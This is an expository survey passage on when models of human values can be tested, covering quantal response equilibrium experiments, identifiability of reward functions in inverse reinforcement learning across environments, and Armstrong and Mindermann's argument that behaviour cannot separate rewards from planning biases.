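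Known payoffs matter even more. The researcher sets them in an experiment but has to infer them in a model of values. If the values are free, Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 fits the person who picks option 1 90% of the time by making option 1 worth 2.2 more than option 2. Steven Berry proved in 1994 that, for any fixed error distribution and any choice probabilities among a given set of options, some set of average utilities reproduces those probabilities. So leaving either the utilities or the errors free can be enough to fit the data, even when the other is fixed.

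The theorem also affects inference, because if every set of payoffs fits the observed frequencies equally well under some allowed errors, the frequencies contain no information about the payoffs. Haile and colleagues note that this is worse than an ordinary failure of identification, in which the data at least rule out some payoffs.

### Repairs to the standard model

Researchers usually start with a restrictive error term, such as logit with one parameter, and loosen it when the model fails. Logit QRE predicts that multiplying a player's payoffs will change behaviour even when the Nash equilibrium stays the same, because larger gaps in value make errors rarer. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, found little support for this prediction. They then let players differ in how error-prone they were, and the model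 fitted significantly better. Haile and colleagues report that other researchers typically estimated a new logit parameter for each set of payoffs. Some of those who tested a single error distribution across payoffs found that it did not fit, although in the traveler's dilemma one distribution did explain how behaviour changed with the payoffs.

Adding more logit parameters could not always explain the behaviour. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) designed a game in which each player had a safe action, which paid 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, which paid 10 or 370. They proved that if players care only about expected money, then under any symmetric errors one of the two players must choose the risky action at least half the time. In the experiment, people in that role chose it 35% of the time overall, and less than half the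 time in each of the six sessions. The researchers kept the logit errors and added risk aversion, which means that doubling a large payoff less than doubles its value to the player.

This repair made new predictions. The estimate of risk aversion, where 0 means indifference to risk, was 0.44 for the new game, and 0.42 and 0.43 for two earlier sets of games that other researchers had run. The same subjects also chose between lotteries with no opponent involved, and those choices gave a lower but similar estimate of 0.31. Risk aversion could also explain why McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber had seen so little effect from larger payoffs. However, the experiment behind the 0.42 estimate paid people in lottery tickets, a method meant to make aversion to money risk irrelevant. Goeree and colleagues concluded that the method had not worked, but the parameter may also have captured something other than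 risk aversion.

Researchers can also extend a model until it includes its competitors. In the cognitive hierarchy model, people reason a limited number of steps ahead and assume that others reason less. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, extends QRE so that players can differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs and can underestimate how strongly others do. One version includes the cognitive hierarchy model as a special case, so no data can favour that model over the whole extended family. The paper's experiments tested narrower versions against each other.

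### Making the better option win more often

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's 2005 paper was a response to an early draft of the theorem. Instead of restricting the errors, they restricted the choice rule directly. A regular quantal response function satisfies four axioms:

- Interiority: every option has some chance of being chosen.
- Continuity: choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- Responsiveness: raising an option's payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
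- Monotonicity: an option with a higher payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower payoff.

Monotonicity rules out the 90% chooser. In games, the axioms can exclude much of the possible behaviour without any assumption about the shape of the error distribution. In matching pennies, the row player wins if the two actions match, and the column player wins if they differ. In Goeree and colleagues' version, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, except that row gets 9 when row plays Up and column plays Left. Up is then the better action for row whenever column plays Left more than one time in six. Left is the better action for column only if row plays Up less than half the time. Monotonicity therefore holds for both players only if row plays Up at least half the time and column plays Left between one sixth and one half of the time. That region covers 1/2 × 1/3, or 16.7%, of all possible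 pairs of frequencies.

The axioms also imply that raising the row player's prize for Up and Left makes row play Up more often, as laboratory subjects do. Nash equilibrium implies no change in how often row plays Up, because row has to keep column indifferent between Left and Right.

Monotonicity is a substantive assumption, though, and reasonable-looking errors can violate it. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal errors whose variances are 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The person almost never picks the option worth 2, because the option worth 3 nearly always beats it, but picks the option worth 1 about 26% of the time. Goeree and colleagues, who gave this example, put the figure at about half, which would require a larger variance. Someone who knows two restaurants well and has only a vague idea of a third might choose this way, but Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic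 evidence that people do.

### Keeping the errors fixed while the choice changes

A researcher can also leave the shape of the errors open but assume that it stays the same when the payoffs change, which economists call the invariance assumption. The errors that explained the 90% chooser then also determine how the person should choose at other payoffs. If option 2 becomes worth 2 instead of 1, the person should never pick option 1, because 1.5 is less than even 1.75. If option 1 becomes worth 10 while option 2 stays at 1, the person should still pick option 1 exactly 90% of the time. A different error distribution could fit other results, but under no distribution would the person pick option 1 less often after it improves. Under invariance, behaviour also cannot change when both payoffs rise by the same amount, because the choice depends only on the difference between them.

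Removing options gives another test. Suppose a person picks A over B 90% of the time and A over C 90% of the time. If the values and errors stay the same when all three are on offer, B and C each beat A at most 10% of the time, so the person must pick A at least 80% of the time. They also can't pick A more than 90% of the time, because A must still beat B to be chosen. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that inequalities of this kind, applied to every subset of the options, capture everything a random-utility model with fixed errors implies. Haile and colleagues thought this approach especially promising because it assumes little. For example, it allows some errors to be larger than others and similar options to have similar errors.

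Invariance across payoffs is more doubtful. Goeree and colleagues observe that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. If errors grow with the stakes, a researcher who assumes they don't will reject the model even for people who respond to payoffs.

### Two hundred games of matching pennies

*Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) uses invariance to test QRE without assuming a particular utility function or error distribution. In the experiment, 100 students in Vienna each played 200 rounds of matching pennies in a fixed role against changing opponents. Each role had one prize that varied from round to round among 20 values between 10 and 48, while the other payoffs stayed at 8 or 16.

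The test relies on the fact that the opponent's prize affects a player only through what the opponent does. When the player's own prize stays at 20 and the opponent's varies, the gap in expected utility between the player's two actions is a linear function of how often the opponent picks each action, which can be observed in the data. Once the researcher has fixed the scale of utility, comparing that gap with the player's own choices traces out the player's error distribution. Repeating this with the player's own prize at 40 gives a second estimate. If utility and errors are the same in every game, the two estimates must agree, so the model is false if they disagree. Earlier tests on experimental data had relaxed only one of the two assumptions. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019), for example, did not specify the error distribution but assumed that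 utility was known. It rejected QRE for the pooled data but could not reject quantal response for over half of the individuals.

Hoelzemann and colleagues found that participants made more very small and very large errors than the logistic distribution implies, and fewer in between. Participants also favoured the action at the top of the screen, as if it paid about €3 more than it did, so their errors did not average zero. A standard QRE analysis assumes no such bias.

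They then tested each participant separately, asking whether that person responded to the opponents' actual behaviour in the way the model requires.

| Assumptions | Participants for whom the researchers rejected quantal response |
|---|---|
| Utility equals money, logistic errors | 70% |
| Only one of these assumptions relaxed | About 50% |
| Both relaxed | 30% |

For the population as a whole, QRE was rejected under every set of assumptions, including one that let error distributions differ between people but gave everyone the same utility function. With 10,000 choices per role, however, even a small misfit is enough for rejection. The versions with flexible errors achieved over 90% of the improvement over random guessing that the best possible smooth model could achieve.

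### What the 30% shows

A fall from 70% to 30% could mean that the conventional assumptions were wrong, or that the looser model can fit almost anyone. Hoelzemann and colleagues ran simulations that help separate these explanations. They simulated players who did follow QRE, but analysed the data with wrongly assumed logistic errors. A test at the 5% level rejected QRE in up to 52% of runs with 200 rounds, and the figure reached 100% with 2,000 rounds. The flexible version rejected QRE in up to 16% of runs with 200 rounds and 7% to 8% with 2,000. Wrong assumptions about errors can therefore produce many of the rejections by themselves.

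The simulations also included the level-k model, in which a player believes that the opponent reasons exactly one step less. For simulated players with such wrong beliefs, the flexible individual test rejected quantal response at least 94% of the time with 200 rounds. For players with correct beliefs, it wrongly rejected quantal response 8% to 13% of the time. The joint test of both players was less reliable with 200 rounds, detecting level-k behaviour in only 26% of runs in the worst case, but with 2,000 rounds it did so in at least 98%. The flexible model therefore did not pass simply because it could fit anything, at least when the alternative was level-k reasoning. It is less clear how well the tests detect other departures, such as errors that grow with the stakes.

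The remaining 30% is well above the simulated rate of false alarms, so some participants probably violated the model, but the result doesn't show which part. They may have cared about what their opponents earned, misjudged how often opponents would pick each action, or made different kinds of errors in different games. The test found no contradiction for the other 70%, but this doesn't show that they follow the model, because it allowed each participant a separate utility function and error distribution.

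Friedman and Gonçalves (2025) extended tests of this kind to a class of two-action games where players hold private information that can vary continuously. In *Quantal response equilibrium with a continuum of types*, they worked out exactly which behaviour QRE allows in these games and used the result to build tests that assume no particular error distribution.

The Vienna experiment also shows that an assumption about errors can change a researcher's conclusions about values. When Hoelzemann and colleagues assumed logistic errors, they strongly rejected the hypothesis that participants valued money in proportion to its amount. When they allowed a flexible error distribution, a curved utility function did hardly better than a straight line, and they found significant risk aversion only for prizes above about €40. A researcher who had kept the logistic errors would have attributed the pattern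 to people's preferences, although the error distribution explains it about as well. The same problem arises when a researcher infers a reward function from a long sequence of actions.

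## Fitting a reward function to behaviour in one environment and in several

In a sequence of choices, each action brings a reward now and also affects what the person faces next. Someone who stays in on Tuesday evening may like staying in, or may want to be rested on Wednesday. A researcher who sees only the choice can't tell how much each motive contributed, so an unrestricted reward function can fit any behaviour in a single environment. The model becomes testable when the researcher observes the same person in a second environment and assumes the reward function has not changed.

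### Choices that affect the future

Most theoretical work on this problem uses entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning. In this model, a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends on both. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures how much the next period matters compared with this one. The person chooses a policy π to maximize the expected value of

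$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big( r(s_t, a_t) + \lambda H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \big).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the choice probabilities, which is highest when the person takes every action equally often, and the positive number λ sets how much entropy counts. The best policy is Boltzmann rationality applied to the long-run value of each action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, E[V(s')].$$

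$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including its consequences, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. A higher λ makes choices more random, so λ corresponds to 1/β.

Taken literally, the entropy term represents a taste for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that people have one, but they show that economists had already derived the same choice probabilities another way. In the economists' version, the person always takes the best action, and each action's reward includes a random part that the person sees but the researcher doesn't. If those parts follow the extreme value distribution behind logit choice, the entropy term equals their average contribution to the reward.

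### A reward for any policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this model can fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Take such a policy, and choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, E[v(s')].$$

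Taking the logarithm of the choice rule and solving for the reward gives the formula. The rest of the proof shows that a person with this reward would value the states at $v$. Any gap between $v$ and the person's values can be at most γ times its own size, and since γ is less than 1, the gap must be zero.

The simplest choice is $v = 0$ in every state, which makes the reward λ log π(a|s). Suppose λ = 1 and the person takes one action 90% of the time and the other 10%. The rewards are then log 0.9 = −0.105 and log 0.1 = −2.303. The Boltzmann formula exponentiates them, which gives back 0.9 and 0.1. The same construction works for every state and every policy, so Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator. If the reward is unrestricted, no amount of data from one environment can refute the model, even though the error distribution is fixed. In the theorem on error distributions, the researcher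 could choose that distribution.

The reward function has more adjustable numbers than a perfect fit requires. With 10 states and 4 actions, it has 40, but the policy has only 30 free probabilities, because the four in each state must sum to 1. The other 10 numbers are the values $v(s)$, which the policy does not determine.

These leftover numbers matter when circumstances change. Suppose that each evening a person is either rested or tired, and either goes out or stays in. In working weeks, going out leaves them tired the next evening and staying in leaves them rested. They go out 75% of the time when rested and 25% when tired. On holiday, whether they are rested or tired depends on what they did during the day, not on the previous evening's choice. The table gives two of the many reward functions that fit their behaviour in working weeks, with λ = 1.

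| | Myopic reward | Forward-looking reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward for going out when rested | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Extra reward for going out when tired | −1.1 | 0 |
| Discounted value of being rested tomorrow | 0 | 1.1 |
| Goes out in working weeks (rested, tired) | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% |
| Goes out on holiday (rested, tired) | 75%, 25% | 90%, 50% |

With the myopic reward, the person prefers staying in when tired and doesn't care about tomorrow. With the forward-looking reward, they like going out more than their behaviour suggests, but hold back to be rested the next day. Other choices of $v$ fit the working weeks equally well, but depending on $v$, the predicted frequency of going out on rested holiday evenings can be anything between 0 and 100%. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that if the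 transition probabilities change at all, the rewards that fitted the old behaviour include some that rank policies in almost opposite orders in the new environment.

### Restrictions that work in one environment

A researcher can make the model testable in a single environment by restricting the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the person is rested or tired. Going out and staying in then differ only in their effect on tomorrow, and that effect is the same in both states. Under this model, the person must therefore go out equally often when rested and when tired, so the frequencies of 75% and 25% refute it.

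A known deadline can have a similar effect. If the researcher knows that nothing after the last evening depends on that evening's choice, then choices on the last evening show how much the person likes going out. Choices on earlier evenings must be consistent with the same reward. Cao and colleagues note that some policies fit no reward that stays constant up to a deadline.

Economists often restrict the model differently, by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known. In a study of serialized fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, for example, the reward for quitting is set to zero. This assumption leaves as many unknown rewards as there are free probabilities in the policy. The data then determine the reward uniquely, but the model can still fit any policy, so it is identified but not falsifiable. If the assumed reward is wrong, the estimates are wrong too, even though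 the model still fits perfectly.

### Adding a second environment

Now suppose the researcher also observes the person on holiday, and assumes that the reward and λ are the same as in working weeks. If the person goes out on 90% of rested holiday evenings, the odds of going out are 9 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the 75% in working weeks. Working weeks therefore divide the odds by 3 on rested evenings. This difference must come from the value of being rested tomorrow, which doesn't depend on how tired the person is tonight, so working weeks must also divide the odds by 3 on tired evenings. If the person goes out on half of their tired holiday evenings, they must go out on 25% of tired evenings in working weeks, and any other long-run frequency refutes the model.

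A short derivation gives the number of such restrictions in general. A reward over $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions contains $|S||A|$ numbers, but adding a constant to all of them changes no behaviour, so only $|S||A| - 1$ matter. Two policies supply $2|S|(|A| - 1)$ free probabilities. The difference is

$$2|S|(|A|-1) - (|S||A|-1) = |S|(|A|-2) + 1,$$

which is at least 1 whenever the person has two or more actions. Since the policies vary smoothly with the reward, a reward with fewer effective numbers than the data can't produce every pair of policies.

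| Environments | Restrictions with 2 states and 2 actions | Restrictions with 10 states and 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | At least 1 | At least 21 |
| Three | At least 3 | At least 51 |

The researcher doesn't need to know λ, because multiplying λ and every reward by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged.

Testing even one restriction can take a lot of data. Suppose the person goes out on 50% of tired evenings in working weeks, instead of the 25% the model requires. With 100 independent evenings of each of the four kinds, the expected discrepancy is about 2.2 standard errors, barely enough to reject the model at the 5% level.

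### When the reward can be recovered

Cao and colleagues also worked out when two environments determine the reward. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities, discount factors or both. If the differences are sufficient, either no reward fits both policies or the reward that does is unique up to a constant. The model is falsifiable because there may be no reward that fits both.

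Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that researchers can check. Write $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the first environment and $P'_a$ for the one in the second, with discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$. For each action, put $I - \gamma P_a$ and $I - \gamma' P'_a$ side by side, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and stack the resulting blocks to form a matrix $M$ with $|S||A|$ rows and $2|S|$ columns. Two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

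$$\operatorname{rank} M = 2|S| - 1.$$

Working weeks and holidays satisfy the condition because their matrix has rank 3. The number of restrictions on the two policies is exactly $|S||A|$ minus the rank, so environments that do less to identify the reward restrict behaviour more. At the extreme, if the two environments are identical, the model requires the two policies to be identical. This tests whether the person behaves consistently but gives no further information about why they behave as they do.

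Researchers cannot identify some parts of a reward function, however many environments they observe. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes something that evolves independently of everything else, including the person's actions, such as the weather. A person may enjoy every sunny evening more, whether they go out or not, but researchers could not learn this from the person's choices between going out and staying in. This gap starts to matter when the person can choose to live somewhere sunnier.

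Environments that differ only slightly may meet the rank condition and still give unreliable estimates, because small errors in the measured frequencies produce large errors in the estimated reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm for choosing which environments to observe. It first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. However, the theory assumes that a common reward exists, so a researcher who doubts this has to check separately whether the estimated reward fits the behaviour in every environment.

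### What must stay the same

The restriction on the evenings depends on several invariance assumptions, and relaxing any of them can remove it. If λ may differ between working weeks and holidays, the model no longer requires the person to go out on 25% of tired evenings in working weeks. It could also fit a frequency of 50%, by treating choices as twice as noisy in working weeks as on holiday. The model would then require only that the person go out less often when tired than when rested in working weeks, as they do on holiday.

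The transition probabilities in the formula are the person's beliefs about what their actions will lead to. Economists usually assume that these beliefs are correct, which Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption. A researcher who may choose the beliefs freely could assume that the person expects a late night to be more tiring when they are already tired. Working weeks could then change the odds by different amounts in the two states.

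A defender can also add "on holiday" to the state, so that going out on holiday has its own reward. The two environments then share no rewards, and each policy can be fitted separately. As with the last apple, the finer description may be accurate, but to be falsifiable it needs a restriction, such as that the extra enjoyment of going out on holiday is the same whether the person is rested or tired.

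### Wrong assumptions that fit the data

A researcher may also assume the wrong choice rule. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when the inferred reward would still have the same best policies as the true reward, and when it would still rank all policies in the same order. The table gives their results for a researcher who has the right discount factor and transition probabilities and uses the reward in the same environment.

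| Assumed choice rule | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A different β |
| Entropy maximization | Some, but with no simple description | A different λ |

Boltzmann rationality is the most robust of the three to misspecification. In these results, a Boltzmann chooser judges each action by its value if they act optimally afterwards. An entropy maximizer also values having many options later. Suppose one action leads to a single option worth 1, and another leads to ten options worth 0 each. With λ = 1 and no discounting, an entropy maximizer takes the second action 79% of the time, although its reward is lower. A researcher who assumed Boltzmann rationality would still wrongly infer that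 the second action was better.

Under any of the standard rules, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead a researcher to infer the wrong reward. Suppose the forward-looking reward is correct, but the researcher doesn't know that going out makes the person tired the next day. The researcher would attribute every choice to that evening's enjoyment and infer the myopic reward. That reward fits the working weeks perfectly, but it implies that the person prefers staying in when tired, although they are actually indifferent.

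Behaviour in two environments may not reveal a wrong discount factor, though a third environment could. The restriction on the evenings is the same for every positive γ, so the four frequencies of 75%, 25%, 90% and 50% fit whether γ is 0.9 or 0.5. But the inferred reward for staying in is 0.12 higher when the person is rested than when they are tired if γ = 0.9, and 1.10 higher if γ = 0.5.

Small errors in these quantities can also have large effects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). Unrelated rewards are typically about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed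 to be less than 0.5 from the true one. The example of the evenings suggests why, because an error of one percentage point in the chance of being tired tomorrow misstates the consequences of going out by 1% of the value of being rested. Data from one environment put no limit on that value, so 1% of it can be large.

These are worst cases, and the true reward may be very different from the ones that lead to these errors. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the problem, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. Their definition also requires that the assumed model could have produced the person's behaviour, so a researcher could not detect the errors they study from a poor fit.

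The discount factor is a serious concern when modelling people. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Behavioural research also suggests that people discount hyperbolically, at a rate that falls as the delay grows, rather than at the constant rate that γ implies. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis of which rewards fit the same behaviour to people who discount in this way.

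### Rewards estimated from people

Rawat and Rust describe a reward function for route choice with 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. An earlier model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data that were not used to fit it. These results show that the models are useful for predicting routes, but predicting new trips in familiar conditions is a weaker test of a reward function than predicting what people do after the consequences of their actions change.

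Other studies use the estimated reward to predict behaviour after such a change. In the study of serialized fiction, researchers predicted how readers would respond if they could wait for free access to an episode. Another group estimated Danish consumers' preferences for cars when taxes on new cars were high, then used those estimates to predict the effects of lower taxes. These predictions could be wrong, but they test the estimated reward only when someone compares them with what readers and car buyers do after the change.

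An experiment could make that comparison directly. The matching-pennies experiment in Vienna did something similar for single choices, by holding each player's utility and errors fixed while the prizes varied. For sequences of actions, Villin and colleagues observe that road conditions are easy to change in a driving simulator, while each demonstration requires a skilled person. A researcher could estimate one reward function from how the same people drive on dry and wet roads, then check whether it predicts how they drive on ice.

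## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

Behaviour in a second environment can refute a reward function only if the researcher has already decided how the person turns rewards into actions. Drivers who brake too late on ice may care little about safety, or they may misjudge how far the car will slide. The planner, the function that maps a reward function to a policy, represents mistakes of this kind. If the researcher can choose the planner freely, she can fit any reward function to any behaviour, in any number of environments. To test a claim about what someone wants, she must also make an assumption about how they make mistakes, or about what their words and feelings reveal.

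### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine a researcher with perfect data. She knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so she can already predict every action and would learn nothing by watching for longer. Her task is to split the policy π into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$. A pair is compatible with the policy if

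$$p(R) = \pi.$$

They prove that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the two compatible, namely one that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could not produce that behaviour under any reward function.

Suppose Nora says every month that she wants to save money, and every month she spends all her pay. Each row of the table explains everything she does.

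| Explanation | What Nora wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To save | She gives too much weight to pleasures close at hand |
| Indifferent | Nothing; every action has reward 0 | She would act this way whatever the rewards were |
| Fully rational | To do exactly what she does; those actions have reward 1 and all others 0 | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
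| Fully anti-rational | To avoid exactly what she does; those actions have reward −1 and all others 0 | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Negated ordinary | To have no savings | She reverses the sign of every reward, then plans as in the ordinary explanation |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, fully rational and fully anti-rational pairs degenerate. Nora's monthly announcement that she wants to save doesn't count against these pairs, because speaking is an action too. The fully rational explanation gives her a reward of 1 for making the announcement and another for going shopping afterwards.

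An AI system acting on Nora's behalf could do great harm by picking the wrong row. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the system follows, under some reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The largest possible shortfall is the widest gap between the best and worst policies under any one reward function. The system's shortfalls under that reward function and under its negative add up to this gap, so at least one of them must be at least half of it.

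In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given a reward function is a weighted average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

It has no value until the researcher says how probable each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply.

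### Why more environments do not settle it

Observing a person in enough environments resolves many ambiguities about their reward function. But it can't determine which combination of planner and reward function produced their behavior, because all the compatible combinations predict the same actions in every situation the person could face.

In the earlier example of evenings out, the person's choices on holiday and in working weeks satisfied a restriction that follows from a single fixed reward function, assuming that people favour actions with higher long-run value. Suppose instead that the person favours actions with lower long-run value, according to the same formula with its sign reversed, and that their reward function is the negative of the inferred one. This model predicts the same choice frequencies in both environments and implies the same restriction. Any behaviour that refuted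 one account would also refute the other, and observing the person in more environments could not distinguish them, although the two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders.

The invariance assumption removes some degenerate pairs. In the fully rational explanation, the person looks only at the immediate reward, so they should act the same in the same state on holiday and at work. If they don't, the explanation fails, unless its defender adds the environment to the state. The indifferent explanation still survives, because its planner can prescribe a different policy for each environment without using the reward.

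### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Other results of this type, known as No Free Lunch theorems, can usually be avoided by giving simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this remedy fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K_L(x)$, the length of the shortest program in the computer language $L$ that outputs a description of $x$. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in its program.

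Take the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that is compatible with Nora's policy. A program that outputs this pair needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, and it will output the policy π. Another short instruction turns π into a planner that ignores its input, written $p_\pi$. Adding a reward of 0 everywhere completes the indifferent pair, so

$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \le K_L(p, R) + c,$$

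where $c$ is the length of the added instructions. The other two degenerate pairs need similar additions. For example, a program can compute the fully rational reward by checking whether an action is the one π prescribes, and its planner only has to search for the highest number. To get the negated version of any pair, the program puts a minus sign in front of both parts.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if converting a pair into any of the degenerate pairs, or into its negation, adds at most $c$ to the length of the shortest program. Their argument, only part of which is a proof, depends on $c$ being small.

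| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy under some planner | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are within $c$ of the simplest compatible pair | Proved for $c$-reasonable languages |
| A pair and its negation are within $c$ of each other | Proved for $c$-reasonable languages |
| Ordinary programming languages are $c$-reasonable for a small $c$ | Argued informally |
| The pair that people would find reasonable is well above the minimum | Conjectured |

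The conjecture matters because even a small $c$ can change probabilities a lot. If the ordinary explanation of Nora's behaviour were the simplest, and the indifferent one needed 20 more bits, a simplicity prior would favour the ordinary one by about a million to one. The proved steps are consistent with this case, because they show only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any rival. The prior would prefer the degenerate pairs only if the reasonable pair were more complex than they are.

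Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to think it is. One is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must include the size of each such effect. They also point out that people have searched for thousands of years for a simple account of human rationality without finding one.

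These reasons show that the reasonable pair is complex, but Nora's policy is also complex, and every compatible pair has to reproduce it. If her brain combines wants with a flawed planning process, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to add something to this program.

Their remaining reason fits this reply better. People disagree about which behaviour is a mistake, and psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same actions in systematically different ways. If several ways of splitting a policy are acceptable, picking one takes information that the policy doesn't contain. The amount depends on how many splits are acceptable, and picking one out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits. The conjecture is plausible, but nobody has shown how large the difference is.

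The negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. The proof limits how far its complexity can be from the original's, but does not establish which is simpler, since that depends on notation. For example, an engineer who minimizes costs needs no more symbols to write the problem down than an economist who maximizes utilities.

### Other languages and other priors

The result is false in some languages. For example, someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs a long program. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. A defender of simplicity might prefer a language with short words for wanting something and for giving in to temptation. That could work, but the choice of vocabulary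 would then contain the normative assumption.

The argument may also seem to prove too much, since physics has similar ambiguities. A physicist could describe the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that simply lists every event. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong discusses a similar case, a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Any observation that refuted general relativity would also refute the angel theory, so no observation could favour one over the other. This does no harm in physics, because an engineer can use either theory and get the same predictions. But two explanations that predict the same behaviour from Nora can imply that she wants different things, and an AI system trying to satisfy her would act very differently depending on which one it used.

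No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so practical priors have to use something else. Armstrong and Mindermann consider several alternatives. Penalizing running time doesn't remove the indifferent pair, since its planner takes barely longer to run than the policy. They sketch a proof that the other degenerate pairs also remain if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but a researcher could still use the indifferent explanation for some states and the fully rational one for the rest.

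Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a prior based on resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and computing power. Habits, for instance, reduce the need to plan. Such a prior allows for mistakes and gives more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it may avoid the problem with simplicity, and it probably does exclude the degenerate pairs. But accounting for limited computation would not be enough to exclude them. The prior does so by also assuming that people are mostly trying to get what they want, which is a normative assumption.

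### A specific bias can be tested

The theorem applies to a researcher who allows every planner, but a researcher who commits to a particular one can be wrong. In hyperbolic discounting, a person divides the value of a reward that is $d$ days away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose that someone values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. Then $k$ is 0.1, and they should also be indifferent between $100 in 30 days and $102.50 in 31 days. If they discounted at a constant rate instead, they should need $110 in 31 days.

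The model also allows only one kind of reversal. A hyperbolic discounter may plan to wait for the larger sum and then take the smaller one when the day comes. They should never choose to wait when the smaller sum is available today but choose the smaller sum when the same choice is moved to next month. If Nora did this, the claim that she is a hyperbolic discounter with a fixed $k$ would be false.

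Passing such a test would support the bias model but wouldn't reveal everything about Nora's reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount non-exponentially, for example hyperbolically, their behaviour generally doesn't determine enough about the reward to identify the best policy. The negated version of the model would also pass the test, so the researcher still has to assume that Nora's planner works in her favour.

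Choosing the wrong model of people's biases can distort the values inferred from their behavior. In a 2017 essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a woman who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. They compare an analysis that assumes she plans optimally apart from random noise with one that also allows for hyperbolic discounting. After she has waited six days, the analysis without discounting assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she completes it, the estimate returns almost to where it started, because only a lot of noise can now explain both the delay and the completion. The analysis with discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

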